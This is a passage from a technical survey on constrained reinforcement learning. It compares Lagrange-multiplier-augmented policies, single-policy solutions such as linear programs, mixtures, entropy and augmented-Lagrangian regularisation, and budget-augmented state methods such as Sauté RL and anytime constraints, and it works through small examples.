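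These networks address a different kind of constraint. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to be safe at every step, not just on average. This creates a separate constraint for every possible starting state, and each constraint needs its own multiplier. A continuous range of states requires infinitely many multipliers, so a network has to approximate them. The paper argues that using a single multiplier for all states tends to make the agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones.

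*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) makes the same distinction. One constraint on a whole trajectory needs only one multiplier, whose best value may depend on where the trajectory starts but not on the agent's current state. A separate constraint at each step would make the multiplier depend on the current state. A-CRL's constraints apply to whole trajectories. Its multipliers change over time as the agent's record changes, so two agents in the same environment state can have different multipliers if their pasts differ, whereas a trained multiplier network would give them the same one.

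The two approaches also treat oscillation in opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues explain that in a multiplier network, the multiplier lags behind the policy and then overshoots, and the network spreads the error to neighbouring states. They dampen the oscillation with a quadratic penalty on constraint violations, and train the network by regression towards a computed target instead of by direct gradient steps. They want the multipliers to converge, after which the agent can act on the environment's state alone. In A-CRL, the policy needs the multiplier as an input for as long as it runs, and in problems like the monitoring example, the multiplier's oscillation makes the agent visit both regions.

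## The case for computing a single policy instead

Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the monitoring problem without a multiplier. The multipliers (1, 1) don't identify this policy, but there may be other ways to find it. If any policy meets the constraints, a discounted CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal stationary policy, though it may have to randomise. An agent could follow such a policy without dual updates, memory or swings between extremes. If the policy is practical to compute, there is much less reason to make the multiplier an input.

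### A linear program over frequencies

The proof of zero duality gap treats the CMDP as a linear program in the occupation measure. For a small problem one can simply solve that program. In the monitoring example, let x₀₁ be the share of all steps on which the agent moves from R0 to R1, x₁₁ the share on which it stays in R1, and so on for the six possible moves. The program is to

maximise x₀₁ + x₀₂ subject to x₀₁ = x₁₀, x₀₂ = x₂₀, x₁₀ + x₁₁ ≥ 1/3 and x₂₀ + x₂₂ ≥ 1/3

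where the six shares are non-negative and sum to 1. The two equations make the agent enter each region as often as it leaves, and the inequalities are the thresholds. The optimal solutions are

x₀₁ = x₁₀ = x₂₂ = t and x₀₂ = x₂₀ = x₁₁ = 1/3 − t, for any t from 0 to 1/3.

We turn these shares into a policy by dividing each one by the total for its state. For example, the probability of staying in R1 is x₁₁/(x₁₀ + x₁₁). At t = 1/6 every probability is 1/2, which is the coin-tossing policy.

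The policy fails from some starting states at the two ends of the range. At t = 0, it always stays in R1, always leaves R2, and always goes from R0 to R2, so an agent that starts in R0 never reaches R1. The shares are a valid long-run average only for an agent that starts in R1 a third of the time. Many solvers return corner solutions, which here are the two ends. Any t strictly between them gives a policy that works from every starting state.

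Discounting removes this problem because the starting distribution then appears in the flow equations. With discounting, each occupation measure corresponds to a single policy, except for that policy's choices in states it never visits. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this correspondence in its proofs, but its algorithm never constructs the measure. The linear program needs the transition probabilities and one variable for every state-action pair, which is easy for a gridworld but infeasible for a robot with a camera.

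### Mixtures and how to average policies

A primal-dual run produces a sequence of policies, and the usual theorems apply to a mixture of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) defines a mixed policy as a distribution over policies, from which the agent draws one at random before its first action and follows it for the whole episode. Mixtures are attractive because, as *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) explains, every expectation under the mixture is the weighted average of the expectations under its members. Mixing therefore makes the set of attainable values convex, as lotteries over contracts do in economics.

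In the monitoring example, we can draw one of the six policies in the switching cycle with equal probability. The expected time in each state is then a third, so the mixture solves the CMDP. But each policy leaves at least one region unvisited, so the agent breaks a constraint in every run. Lu and colleagues raise this objection to mixtures in safety-critical applications, and also object to the memory needed to store every intermediate policy. The algorithm in *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in qπ-realizable Constrained MDPs* (2024) must return a mixture, so it stores the regression weights from the whole run and rebuilds past policies from them when needed.

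Merging the six policies into one would be better, but the obvious way to do it, averaging their action probabilities in each state, breaks both constraints. Only one of the six stays in R1 and the other five leave at once, so the merged policy stays with probability 1/6. The same holds in R2, and from R0 the merged policy goes to either region with probability 1/2. A visit to a region then lasts 6/5 of a step on average, and the agent spends one step in R0 between visits. It therefore spends 5/11 of its time in R0 and 3/11, about 27%, in each region.

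The mistake is to give each policy the same weight in every state. Over the cycle, the agent spends one epoch in R1 under the policy that stays there, and another epoch's worth of time in R1 during the two epochs in which it alternates between R0 and R1. So half of its steps from R1 are stays. If we weight each policy by the time it spends in the state, the merged policy stays in R1 with probability 1/2, which is optimal.

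| How the six policies are combined | Chance of staying in R1 | Long-run time in R0, R1, R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one and keep it | 0 or 1, depending on the draw | a third each in expectation, but not in any single run |
| Average the action probabilities in each state | 1/6 | 5/11, 3/11, 3/11 |
| Weight each policy by its time in the state | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In general, if policy k has weight αₖ and occupation measure μₖ, the merged policy is

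π(a | s) = (α₁μ₁(s, a) + α₂μ₂(s, a) + …) / (α₁μ₁(s) + α₂μ₂(s) + …)

where μₖ(s) is the total time that policy k spends in state s. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) uses the same fact: a mixture's state-action frequencies are the weighted average of its members', and a single policy can reproduce them. With long-run averages, the caution about starting states still applies.

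In a remark on primal averaging, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues define a single average policy as (1/K) times the sum of the policies π(λₖ), and they claim that drawing actions from it gives the same long-run behaviour as A-CRL. If the sum is an average of action probabilities, the claim is false in their own monitoring example, where the agent spends 27% of its time in R1 instead of 33%. The claim is correct if the average is over occupation measures. It is also correct, apart from steps lost in moving between regions, if the agent draws a new policy for each epoch and follows it until the epoch ends.

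They set primal averaging aside for a different reason. Averaging the weights of several neural networks doesn't average their behaviour, and storing every network is impractical. Both points are true, but one can avoid both problems by storing the agent's steps instead of its policies. A log of the states visited and the actions taken already weights each policy by the time it spent in each state. In the monitoring example, one only has to count how often the agent stayed in R1. In a larger problem, one can fit a single policy to the log by supervised learning.

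### Imitating a primal-dual run

Two papers on wireless networks do something close to this. Many transmitters, each with its own receiver, share a channel and interfere with their neighbours. The operator chooses transmit powers to maximise the average data rate while giving every receiver a minimum long-run rate. Pairs that interfere strongly often do best by taking turns, so the optimum is a distribution over power settings rather than a single setting.

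Uslu, Hadou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Diffusion Models for Resource Allocation in Wireless Networks*, trained a diffusion model to imitate such a distribution. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into samples that resemble its training data, and it can represent distributions with several separate peaks. The training samples came from an expert, a multiplier-augmented policy with a running dual update. On test networks of 200 pairs, the diffusion model matched the expert's average rate and most percentiles of the receivers' rates, but fell short for the worst-served receivers. The researchers attribute the shortfall to a training loss that ignores how sensitive the constraints are to errors.

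Uslu, Hadou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Signal Diffusion Models for Wireless Resource Allocation*, scaled the method up to networks of 400 pairs. They ran a primal-dual algorithm on each network until its averages settled, and used its last 200 power settings as training samples. In the run they plot, every one of the late settings left at least 20% of receivers below their minimum rate, although the average over settings met the constraints. This is the same pattern as in the monitoring example. With a minimum rate of 0.6 bits per second per hertz, the results after 100 time slots were:

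| Policy | Rate at the 1st percentile | Rate at the 5th percentile | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual expert | 0.61 | above 0.7 | 2.85 |
| Diffusion model | 0.48 | above 0.7 | 2.97 |
| Expert's mean setting, held fixed | 0.14 | 0.48 | 2.85 |
| Full power | 0.06 | 0.26 | 3.14 |

The third row uses the expert's average powers, without the randomness. Interfering pairs no longer take turns, and the 5th-percentile rate falls below the minimum. The diffusion model keeps most of the benefit of randomness, but the worst 1% of receivers still fall below the minimum rate. Its higher mean rate suggests that it lowers their rates to raise those of the other receivers.

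Wireless power control is easier than the monitoring problem in one respect, because the transmit powers do not affect the channel state. All policies therefore face the same distribution of states, and plain and time-weighted averaging give the same result. When actions do change the state, an imitator's small errors can lead it into states that are rare in the log, where it has few examples to copy. The wireless results show that a generative model can store the right distribution, but they do not test whether an imitator keeps to its constraints over a long run in a CMDP.

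### Using entropy to break ties

Imitation requires a primal-dual run to copy. Another approach changes the objective slightly so that the best policy is unique, usually by adding τ times the entropy of the agent's action choices, where τ is a small positive number. Entropy measures how random a choice is. With two actions, it is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and ln 2, about 0.69, if it picks each with equal probability.

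In the monitoring example at λ = (1, 1), every policy has a Lagrangian of 1/3, so with the bonus each one scores

1/3 + τ · (average entropy of its choices).

There are two possible moves in every state, so the regularization term is largest when the agent always chooses between them with equal probability. For any τ above 0, this uniform policy is the unique maximiser and also the constrained optimum. The dual function no longer has a kink at (1, 1), and its slope there is zero because the uniform policy meets both thresholds exactly. The best multipliers are therefore still (1, 1), and now they determine the policy.

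The result is not usually this neat. If the threshold for R1 rises to 0.4, the uniform policy is still the unique maximiser at (1, 1), but it spends only a third of its time in R1. The best multipliers then move away from (1, 1), by an amount proportional to τ, so that the policy visits R1 often enough. The policy still loses no reward, because the two thresholds together fix the time it spends in R0.

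The bonus reduces reward when the optimal policy does not need the randomness it encourages. If both thresholds are 0.2, for example, the agent can meet them without ever staying in a region, and it spends half of its time in R0. With τ = 0.5, the bonus makes it stay in a region on 23% of the steps it takes from there, and its time in R0 falls to about 44%. With τ = 0.1, it stays on only 0.5% of those steps, and the loss nearly disappears. Lu and colleagues prove that, in general, the reward lost to the bonus is at most proportional to τ.

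A very small τ makes the policy change sharply with the multiplier, so the multiplier must be more accurate and the dual update must take smaller steps. As τ approaches zero, this change becomes the sudden jump that caused the original problem. Much of the recent theory is about how to manage this trade-off.

### A method that returns one policy

The October 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues gives a simple algorithm for discounted CMDPs. In each round, it takes K steps to improve the policy for the combined reward plus the entropy bonus, with the multipliers fixed. It then measures the policy's surplus on each constraint and sets

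new λᵢ = (1 − βμ)λᵢ − β(Vᵢ(π) − cᵢ)

where β is the step size, and cuts the result off at zero and at an upper bound. The small number μ pulls the multipliers towards zero, which helps them settle. After the last round, the algorithm solves the regularised problem once more at the final multipliers and returns that policy.

If K is large enough to solve the inner problem accurately, the method is a form of dual descent. With K = 1, it is an ordinary single-loop primal-dual method with two regularising terms. One policy step per round can be enough because the multipliers change only slightly between rounds, so the last policy is close to the new target. Once the error is small, each policy step roughly squares it.

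The paper illustrates the effect on a bandit, a problem with a single state. The agent chooses between two arms, the first with a main reward of 1 and the second with a constraint reward of 1, and the constraint reward must average at least 0.7. The optimal policy chooses the first arm with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.7. A natural policy gradient primal-dual method from 2020 keeps oscillating around this policy. Whenever λ is above 1, the method multiplies the odds of the second arm by a factor above 1, so the odds keep rising after the probability has passed 0.7, until λ falls below 1.

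In the new method, the odds of the second arm are e^((λ − 1)/τ) and do not depend on earlier policies. The probability rises smoothly as λ passes 1, and the run settles without oscillating. With the settings Lu and colleagues used, τ = μ = 0.01, it converges to a small constraint violation rather than the zero violation they describe. The update stops changing λ when the second arm's probability is 0.7 − μλ, or about 0.69, so the pull on the multipliers leaves a shortfall of about 0.01. In the paper's general bound, too, the entropy bonus reduces reward in proportion to τ, and the pull on the multipliers increases constraint violation in proportion to μ.

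To reduce both errors to a target ε, we must shrink τ and μ with ε. The table gives the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed, omitting logarithmic factors.

| Version | Evaluations needed | Extra work when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Dual descent, inner problem solved accurately | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| One policy step per round, any starting policy | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| One policy step per round, good starting policy | 1/ε^3.5 | about 11 times |
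| Two policy steps per round, good starting policy | 1/ε^2.75 | about 7 times |

A good starting policy is cheap, since it only requires solving the first inner problem accurately.

Earlier papers had proved last-iterate guarantees, but under restrictive conditions. In 2022, Ying and co-authors proved a rate of 1/ε² for a more complicated dual method. They assumed that the initial distribution gives every state a positive probability, which rules out a robot that always starts from its charging dock. In 2023, Ding and co-authors proved a rate of 1/ε⁶ for a single-loop method. They made the same assumption, allowed only one constraint and limited how small an action's probability could be. In 2024, Müller and co-authors dropped the assumption about starting states, but their method required a fixed finite horizon and had a rate of 1/ε¹⁰. The October paper allows several constraints and any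 starting distribution, but it still requires Slater's condition, and its main theorems assume exact policy evaluation.

Its larger tests are two gridworlds with 21 and 25 states. The new method converged fastest of the six compared, without oscillating. Extra tuning does not seem to explain this, since the search covered four settings for the new method and 75 for each of two others. But every run started from a uniformly random state, so the tests satisfy the assumption that the theory removes.

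### A tie-breaker without the same bias

The May 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues breaks ties differently, with a quadratic penalty on constraint violations. This is the augmented Lagrangian method, a classic technique that augments the objective and not the state. In the monitoring example at λ = (1, 1), a policy's score becomes

1/3 − (β/2) · [(V₁ − 1/3)² + (V₂ − 1/3)²]

as long as neither surplus exceeds 1/β, where β is now the strength of the penalty. Larger surpluses score worse still. Only policies with exactly the right expected time in each region reach the maximum, and all of them are optimal. There is no bias to remove.

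The same holds for any CMDP with zero duality gap. At λ⋆ no policy has an ordinary Lagrangian above P⋆, and the penalty lowers the value of any policy that violates a constraint, so such a policy cannot maximise the penalised Lagrangian. This limits what the tie at λ⋆ implies, because a slightly different function of the same multipliers can separate the optimal policy from those tied with it.

The penalty makes the inner problem harder because it depends on the policy's average performance. The weight on constraint i is λᵢ plus β times the policy's current shortfall, cut off at zero. The reward therefore changes whenever the policy does, so the standard Bellman equation, which assumes a fixed reward, does not apply directly. Lu and colleagues prove a rate of 1/ε⁶ for this method, assuming that the agent may start in any state.

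### What the multiplier input still offers

The argument about storage now applies mainly to mixtures, since last-iterate methods and diffusion models each return a single policy. Storage can still be a problem in some of these methods, because the exact policy update adds up all past value estimates. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) address this in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* by fitting each update to a policy with a fixed number of parameters. Their guarantees also cover agents that must explore an unknown environment. For small, fully enumerated problems of this kind, they reduce the number of episodes needed from about 1/ε¹⁴ to 1/ε⁶.

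Function approximation is a more serious difficulty. The October paper extends its rate to log-linear policies, whose action probabilities depend on a weighted sum of given features. The features must then represent the values to within an error of order ε⁴. Ignoring constants, a target of ε = 0.1 would require an error of at most 0.0001. The May paper reports performance comparable to established methods for neural networks trained on continuous control tasks, but gives no guarantee for those networks.

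A-CRL's theorem does not cover imperfect networks either, but its dual update provides feedback. If a fixed policy spends 31% of its time in R1 because of an approximation error, it will keep doing so. With A-CRL, the same shortfall raises λ₁ until the agent changes its behaviour, provided the network still responds to a larger multiplier.

Feedback also helps when conditions change. Suppose a fault in R1 pushes the agent out on a fifth of its attempts to stay there. The coin-tossing policy then spends only 5/17 of its time in R1, about 29%, and does not correct for this. An A-CRL agent can keep using the policies it learned before the fault. The sum of its multipliers still falls whenever the larger one is above 1, so the multipliers stay bounded and the average shortfall goes to zero. If the threshold is raised, the operator must also recompute a single policy, while A-CRL can adjust without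 retraining.

A single policy can prepare for some changes by taking them as inputs, as the 2026 diffusion model by Uslu and colleagues does with the minimum rate. The model was trained on minimum rates from 0.4 to 0.8, and its 5th-percentile rate stayed above the minimum for values from 0.3 to 0.8. Above 0.8, the rates of the worst-served receivers dropped sharply, and a model that only generates samples cannot detect this. A good single policy does, however, avoid the initial period of poor service that comes with dual updates. Uslu and colleagues argue that this drawback remains even if the learning happens offline, because using the step size to shorten the period worsens long-run performance.

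Having several agents creates another difficulty, because two robots that randomize independently will sometimes choose the same region and leave the other empty. Agorio and colleagues avoid this by letting the agents share multipliers. A single joint policy could avoid it too, but the robots would need a common source of randomness.

The published experiments do not settle which approach is better. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues compared A-CRL with an unregularised primal-dual learner, the method that last-iterate papers were written to improve on. The October paper compared its method only with others that do not use the multiplier as an input. The 2025 wireless paper comes closest to a direct comparison. In its experiments, the multiplier-augmented expert served the worst-off receivers better than the single policy trained to copy it, but that policy had no constraint in its training loss,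 so it is not the strongest single-policy alternative.

A fair test would use a CMDP in which the main reward conflicts with the constraints and the best multipliers leave a tie between policies. Each method would get the same total training, including what A-CRL needs to cover a range of multipliers and what the regularised method needs to tune τ and μ. The test should also include a policy fitted to the log of A-CRL's own run, to show how much of the benefit depends on continued updates. The results should give the mean and the spread across individual runs. Half of the runs should keep the environment and thresholds fixed, and the other half should change one of them partway through without retraining.

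## The case for putting the remaining budget in the state

A car with 40 litres of fuel cannot finish a trip that needs 45, even if its trips need only 35 on average. For limits like this, an agent can track its remaining budget instead of a multiplier. A budget-augmented policy takes the environment's state and the remaining budget as inputs, and the designer changes the reward so that the agent gains nothing by exceeding the budget. These two changes are usually made together, but they have separate effects.

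### Two rounds with a budget of one

Suppose an agent plays two rounds. In each round it can take a safe action, which has zero reward and zero cost, or a risky action, which has a reward of 1 and, with probability 1/2, a cost of 1. Its cost budget for the whole episode is 1.

If the limit applies to expected cost, the agent can take the risky action twice, since this costs 1 on average. It earns 2, but in a quarter of episodes both costs occur and it spends twice its budget.

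If the limit must hold almost surely, an agent that sees its remaining budget can take the risky action in the first round and repeat it only if the first one incurred no cost. Its average reward is 1.5, and it never exceeds the limit. An agent that cannot see its budget has no way to make the second action depend on the first one's cost. Since two risky actions in the same episode might each incur a cost of 1 and together exceed the limit, it can take only one, for a reward of 1.

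| Best average reward | Expected cost at most 1 | Cost at most 1 in every episode |
|---|---|---|
| Policy does not see the budget | 2 | 1 |
| Policy sees the budget | 2 | 1.5 |

Under the expected-cost limit, adding the remaining budget to the state changes nothing, and the best policy still overspends in a quarter of episodes. The stricter constraint prevents overspending, and including the remaining budget in the state then recovers half of the reward lost to that constraint.

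The budget can even be put to bad use if the constraint stays the same. Suppose we lower the expected-cost limit to 3/4, so that the agent can take 1.5 risky actions on average. Three policies then earn the maximum of 1.5. All of them take the risky action first, and they differ in when they repeat it:

| When the agent repeats the risky action | Episodes that cost more than 1 |
|---|---|
| Only if the first one cost nothing | none |
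| On a coin toss | 1/8 |
| Only if the first one cost 1 | 1/4 |

The first and last policies both use the budget as an input, and they are the safest and the least safe of the three. An expected-cost limit gives no reason to choose between them, and neither does the best multiplier, λ⋆ = 2, which makes a risky action worth 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0 and so leaves all policies tied.

### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, change both the state and the constraint. The name is short for "safety augmented". Write l for the cost of a step, d for the budget and γ for the discount factor on costs. The remaining budget z starts at d, and after each step

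new z = (z − l)/γ

The update subtracts each step's cost from the remaining budget and divides the result by the discount factor γ, which has no effect when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, later costs count for less, so the same budget covers more of them. Dividing by γ accounts for this and keeps the update rule the same at every step. For example, if γ = 0.9 and a step incurs no cost, a remaining budget of 9 becomes 10.

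Costs in this model are never negative, so an agent that exceeds its budget cannot get back within it. A limit on the total cost is therefore the same as requiring the remaining budget z to be at least zero at every step. Sauté RL enforces this by giving the agent its normal reward while z ≥ 0 and a reward of −n, for some large n, at every step where z is negative.

Sootla and colleagues prove that for any finite n this is an ordinary MDP, with an optimal policy that depends only on s and z. As n grows, the optimal values converge to those of a problem with an infinite penalty. If that limiting problem has an optimal policy with a finite expected loss, the policy is also optimal under the almost-sure constraint. This is because a policy with any chance of overspending would have an infinite expected loss, and for policies that never overspend the two problems have the same objective.

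The technical assumptions are mild, but the requirement of a finite loss can be hard to meet. Sootla and colleagues mention that Gaussian transition noise fits their assumptions. But if such noise can push the agent into a costly region from anywhere, and keep it there long enough to exceed the budget, every policy has some chance of exceeding it. The infinite-penalty problem then has no solution with finite loss, and the optimality result doesn't apply.

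No finite penalty is large enough for every problem. Suppose each overspent episode in the two-round example incurs a penalty of n. After a first cost, a second risky action gains 1 and incurs the penalty half of the time, so an agent that sees its budget stops if n is above 2. An agent that doesn't see its budget compares 2 − n/4 for two risky actions with 1 for a single one, so it avoids the second only if n is above 4. If a risky action had a cost of 1 only once in a thousand times, even the agent that sees its budget would need n above 1,000 to stop.

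### Removing unsafe actions

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid having to choose a penalty by removing actions. Their anytime constraint requires the running total of costs to stay within the budget at every step, with probability one. Because costs can be negative, as when a car refuels, checking only the final total could miss an earlier violation.

The method builds a list of pairs, each containing a state and the cost so far, starting with the initial state and zero cost. At each pair, it keeps only the actions whose largest possible immediate cost fits within the remaining budget, and it adds the pairs that these actions can lead to. If costs take finitely many values, the result is a finite MDP without constraints, which any standard algorithm can solve. Some pairs are dead ends with no safe action left. These have a value of minus infinity,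 so the solver avoids them. In the two-round example, the method removes the risky action from the second round if the agent has already spent 1, which gives the optimum of 1.5.

McMahan and Zhu prove that this method finds an optimal policy, and that a deterministic policy always suffices. Under an anytime constraint, every action that a randomised policy might take must be safe, so the agent can pick the best of them. In CMDPs whose limits apply only in expectation, an optimal policy may have to randomise.

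Their proofs use a two-step problem to show how much knowing the remaining budget can matter. The first step costs the whole budget B with probability 1/2, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent can take a reward of x at a cost of B. An agent that knows its remaining budget takes the reward only when the first step cost nothing, so it gets x/2 on average. An agent that doesn't know can never take the reward without risking a total cost of 2B, so it gets nothing, however large x is. If only its expected cost is limited to B, the second agent's optimal policy takes the reward half of the time and incurs a cost of 2B in a quarter of episodes. Lowering that limit until the total cost never exceeds B also reduces the agent's reward to zero.

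The stricter guarantee makes the problem harder to solve. A finite CMDP with expected limits reduces to a linear program, but McMahan and Zhu show that the anytime version is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing valuable items within a weight limit. With two budgets, even finding a policy that keeps to both is NP-hard. The problem is hard because the number of different totals the agent may have spent can double at every step. If all costs are multiples of a unit that is not too small, there are far fewer totals and the method is efficient.

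When tracking the exact remaining budget is too slow, the agent can round costs down. In an episode of H steps, rounding down to multiples of ε/H gives a policy that earns at least as much as the true optimum and overspends by at most ε. On random knapsack problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the rounded version, with ε set to 10% of the budget, took two seconds for 100 steps.

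A designer who cannot accept any overspending can run the rounded method with a budget of B − ε. This may lose a lot of reward, because the optimal value can drop suddenly as the budget shrinks. In the two-round example, a budget of 0.99 lowers the optimum from 1.5 to 0, because even one risky action might cost 1.

### Penalties for other kinds of limit

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, use the cost so far as a state variable for several kinds of limit. Let D be the total cost of an episode and d the limit. An episode that stays within the limit keeps its normal reward, and one that exceeds it loses w times D, where w is a fixed penalty weight. The agent therefore maximises

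expected reward − w · E[D, counted only in episodes where D > d]

Unlike the weight w, a multiplier penalizes cost in every episode, including those within the limit. To state the results, let G be the best reward without any limit minus the best reward when every episode must stay within d. Let φ be d minus the largest amount that episodes within the limit can contribute to the expected cost under any policy.

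| Limit | Penalty weight | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case: D ≤ d in every episode | infinite | optimal |
| Expected cost: E[D] ≤ d | at least G/φ | within the limit |
| Value at risk: P(D > d) ≤ α | at least G/(αd) | within the limit |

The last two results guarantee that the policy meets the limit, but not that it is the best policy that does. In the two-round example with d = 1, G is 0.5 and φ is 0.25, so the bound for expected cost is w = 2. At this weight, the agent stops after a first cost and earns 1.5, although the expected-cost limit allows it to earn 2. The bound can also be infinite, because φ is zero if some policy always has a cost of exactly d.

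There is a deeper problem with the value-at-risk limit. Suppose at most 10% of episodes may overspend. In the two-round example, the best policy then takes a second risky action 40% of the time after a first cost, and earns 1.7. No penalty weight w singles out this policy. After a first cost, a second risky action gains 1 and has an even chance of losing 2w, so the agent always takes it if w is below 1, never takes it if w is above 1, and is indifferent at w = 1. This is the primal recovery problem again, with a penalty weight in place of the multiplier.

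Jiang and colleagues also prove an equivalence for a modified penalty that doesn't depend on the size of the costs. For each weight w, the resulting policy is optimal for some risk level α, but the designer chooses w, and α follows from it. In the two-round example, a low weight gives α = 1/4 and a high weight gives α = 0, while α = 10% can arise only from a tie.

Jiang and colleagues have a similar result for a limit on the expected excess, which is the average of D − d over all episodes, with episodes where D is below d counted as zero. They call this quantity conditional value at risk (CVaR), but that term usually means the average cost in the worst share of episodes, such as the worst 5%. For example, when the agent always takes two risky actions, the expected excess is 1/4, but the average cost in the worst quarter of episodes is 2. In this result too, the choice of w determines which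 limit the policy is optimal for.

Jiang and colleagues tested two learning algorithms with these penalties on a grid with pits, where the expected cost had to stay below 2. Both met the limit after about 1,000 episodes, while two earlier safe-learning methods did not. During training, the weight shrank by 5% whenever the highest cost in a batch of recent episodes was below the limit, until it reached a preset floor. Unlike the dual update, this rule can never raise the weight. Because it uses the highest cost rather than the average, it is also more cautious than an expected-cost limit requires. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting weight and the floor may need tuning for each environment.

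### Early experiments and budget schedules

Sauté RL is easy to use, since a designer only has to wrap the environment in code that tracks the budget and changes the reward. In 2022 experiments, Sootla and colleagues combined it with three standard learning algorithms on a pendulum swing-up task. They tested five trained policies per algorithm for 100 episodes each, and no episode exceeded the budget. With Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms, some episodes did. Sootla and colleagues describe the Sauté policies as safe with probability one, but 500 episodes without a violation are also compatible with a violation rate of about 0.6%. On a more complex navigation task, a few episodes exceeded the budget.

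In another of their tests, they kept the penalty but removed the budget from the policy's inputs. An agent balancing a double pendulum then spent much less than its budget and performed worse, like the blind agent in the two-round example, which gets 1 instead of 1.5. Removing the input did little harm in the swing-up task, where all episodes began near the same position and so had similar costs at each point in time. Raising the penalty size n from 0 to 100 reduced overspending, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 led to more outliers, probably for numerical reasons.

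A budget-augmented policy can work with several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few episodes that exceeded the budget. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budget more reliably. An operator can also change A-CRL's thresholds after training, although Sootla and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage over A-CRL.

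Later that year, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduced Simmer, a method that aims to reduce overspending during training by starting with a strict budget and gradually relaxing it to the target. One version adjusts the budget with a feedback controller, and another learns when to raise or lower it. In the pendulum task, both reduced the number of training episodes that overspent, though not the initial burst of violations. On standard navigation benchmarks, a simple schedule that raised the budget from 10 to 25 earned about as much reward as a strong Lagrangian method, generally with lower safety cost. Simmer needs more training data, because the agent has to learn a series of policies.

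The Simmer paper also adds the budget to the state under an expected-cost limit, and argues that the optimal policy must depend on it there too. In its example, a robot has two safe routes that cross, and its choice at the crossing must depend on which route it took, because switching routes could break the limit. This argument is good under an almost-sure limit, but not under an average one. Suppose one route uses its whole budget before the crossing and the other uses it after. A robot that takes each route half of the time, and leaves the crossing by either route at random regardless of how it arrived, will sometimes use twice the budget and equally often use none, so its average cost is unchanged.

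The experiments show that including the remaining budget in the state can make learning easier. On the pendulum, a Lagrangian learner with this input almost never exceeded its average limit, while the same learner without it struggled to converge at the same settings. Sootla and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent can see throughout the episode how much of the budget it has used, instead of finding out only at the end that it has used too much.

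### How the multiplier and the budget differ

The two inputs carry nearly the same information. Recall that without the cut-off at zero, a multiplier that starts at zero equals the accumulated shortfall times the step size. If an episode lasts T steps, with an allowance of d/T and a dual update at each step, then after t steps with undiscounted costs

λ = η · (d(1 − t/T) − z)

An agent that spends evenly would have d(1 − t/T) left, while this agent has z left. An agent that knows the time can therefore work out the multiplier from the remaining budget, or the reverse. Cutting the multiplier off at zero breaks this link, because the remaining budget still includes past savings that the multiplier no longer reflects.

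A budget-augmented agent learns with the remaining budget z changing, so unlike an A-CRL agent, it can take into account that using budget now will limit its choices later.

We can see the difference by running A-CRL on the two-round example, with a dual update after each round. The multiplier λ starts at zero, so the agent takes the risky action. If the cost is 0, λ stays at zero and the agent repeats the action. If the cost is 1, λ rises to η/2, and a second risky action is worth 1 − η/4. With η = 0.5, that value is 0.875, so the agent repeats the action and exceeds the budget in a quarter of episodes. With η above 4, the agent stops taking the risky action after a first cost and earns 1.5 on average, the same as the best budget-augmented policy.

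The multiplier contains the information the agent needs, but here it acts as a hard limit only if the step size is very large, and A-CRL's guarantee on the reward weakens as the step size grows. If the budget were 1/2, even a large step size would not help, because an agent that starts with λ = 0 would take a risky action that exceeds the budget.

The rewards are also more alike than they seem. Let g be the surplus on the constraint in one step, and let y be the accumulated shortfall, so that new y = y − g. Without the cut-off, λ = ηy. Squaring the update for y and rearranging gives

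λg = ηy²/2 − η(new y)²/2 + ηg²/2

The left-hand side is the constraint term in the combined reward. The first two terms on the right are the decrease in ηy²/2, a quadratic penalty on the accumulated shortfall. The last term is small if η is small. If an agent took into account its effect on the multiplier, adding the multiplier to its state would therefore be almost the same as adding the accumulated shortfall and penalising that shortfall quadratically.

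### The Huber potential

A September 2026 paper by Yu, Bae and Lee, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, uses a penalty of this kind for long-run averages. The state includes the accumulated shortfall y, and the penalty is a Huber potential with parameters Λ and W:

- Φ(y) = 0 if y ≤ 0
- Φ(y) = Λy²/(2W) if 0 < y ≤ W
- Φ(y) = Λ(y − W/2) if y > W

At each step, the agent receives r₀ + Φ(y) − Φ(new y). When we add up these rewards, the penalties telescope, because the potential subtracted at one step is added back at the next. Only the first and last remain, and the first is zero. The total is therefore

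(total main reward) − Φ(final shortfall)

With Λ = 2 and W = 10, for example, an agent loses 0.3 when its shortfall grows from 1 to 2 and gets the 0.3 back when the shortfall returns to 1. An agent that falls behind and then catches up therefore loses nothing overall.

A quadratic penalty would telescope too, but it gets steeper as the shortfall grows. Over T steps, the penalty for a single step could grow in proportion to T, which would ruin the bounds. An exponential penalty has the same defect. The Huber potential avoids this because its slope never exceeds Λ. Its quadratic part makes the slope change gradually, which the proof also requires. The slope is comparable to A-CRL's multiplier, with an effective step size of Λ/W and an upper limit of Λ.

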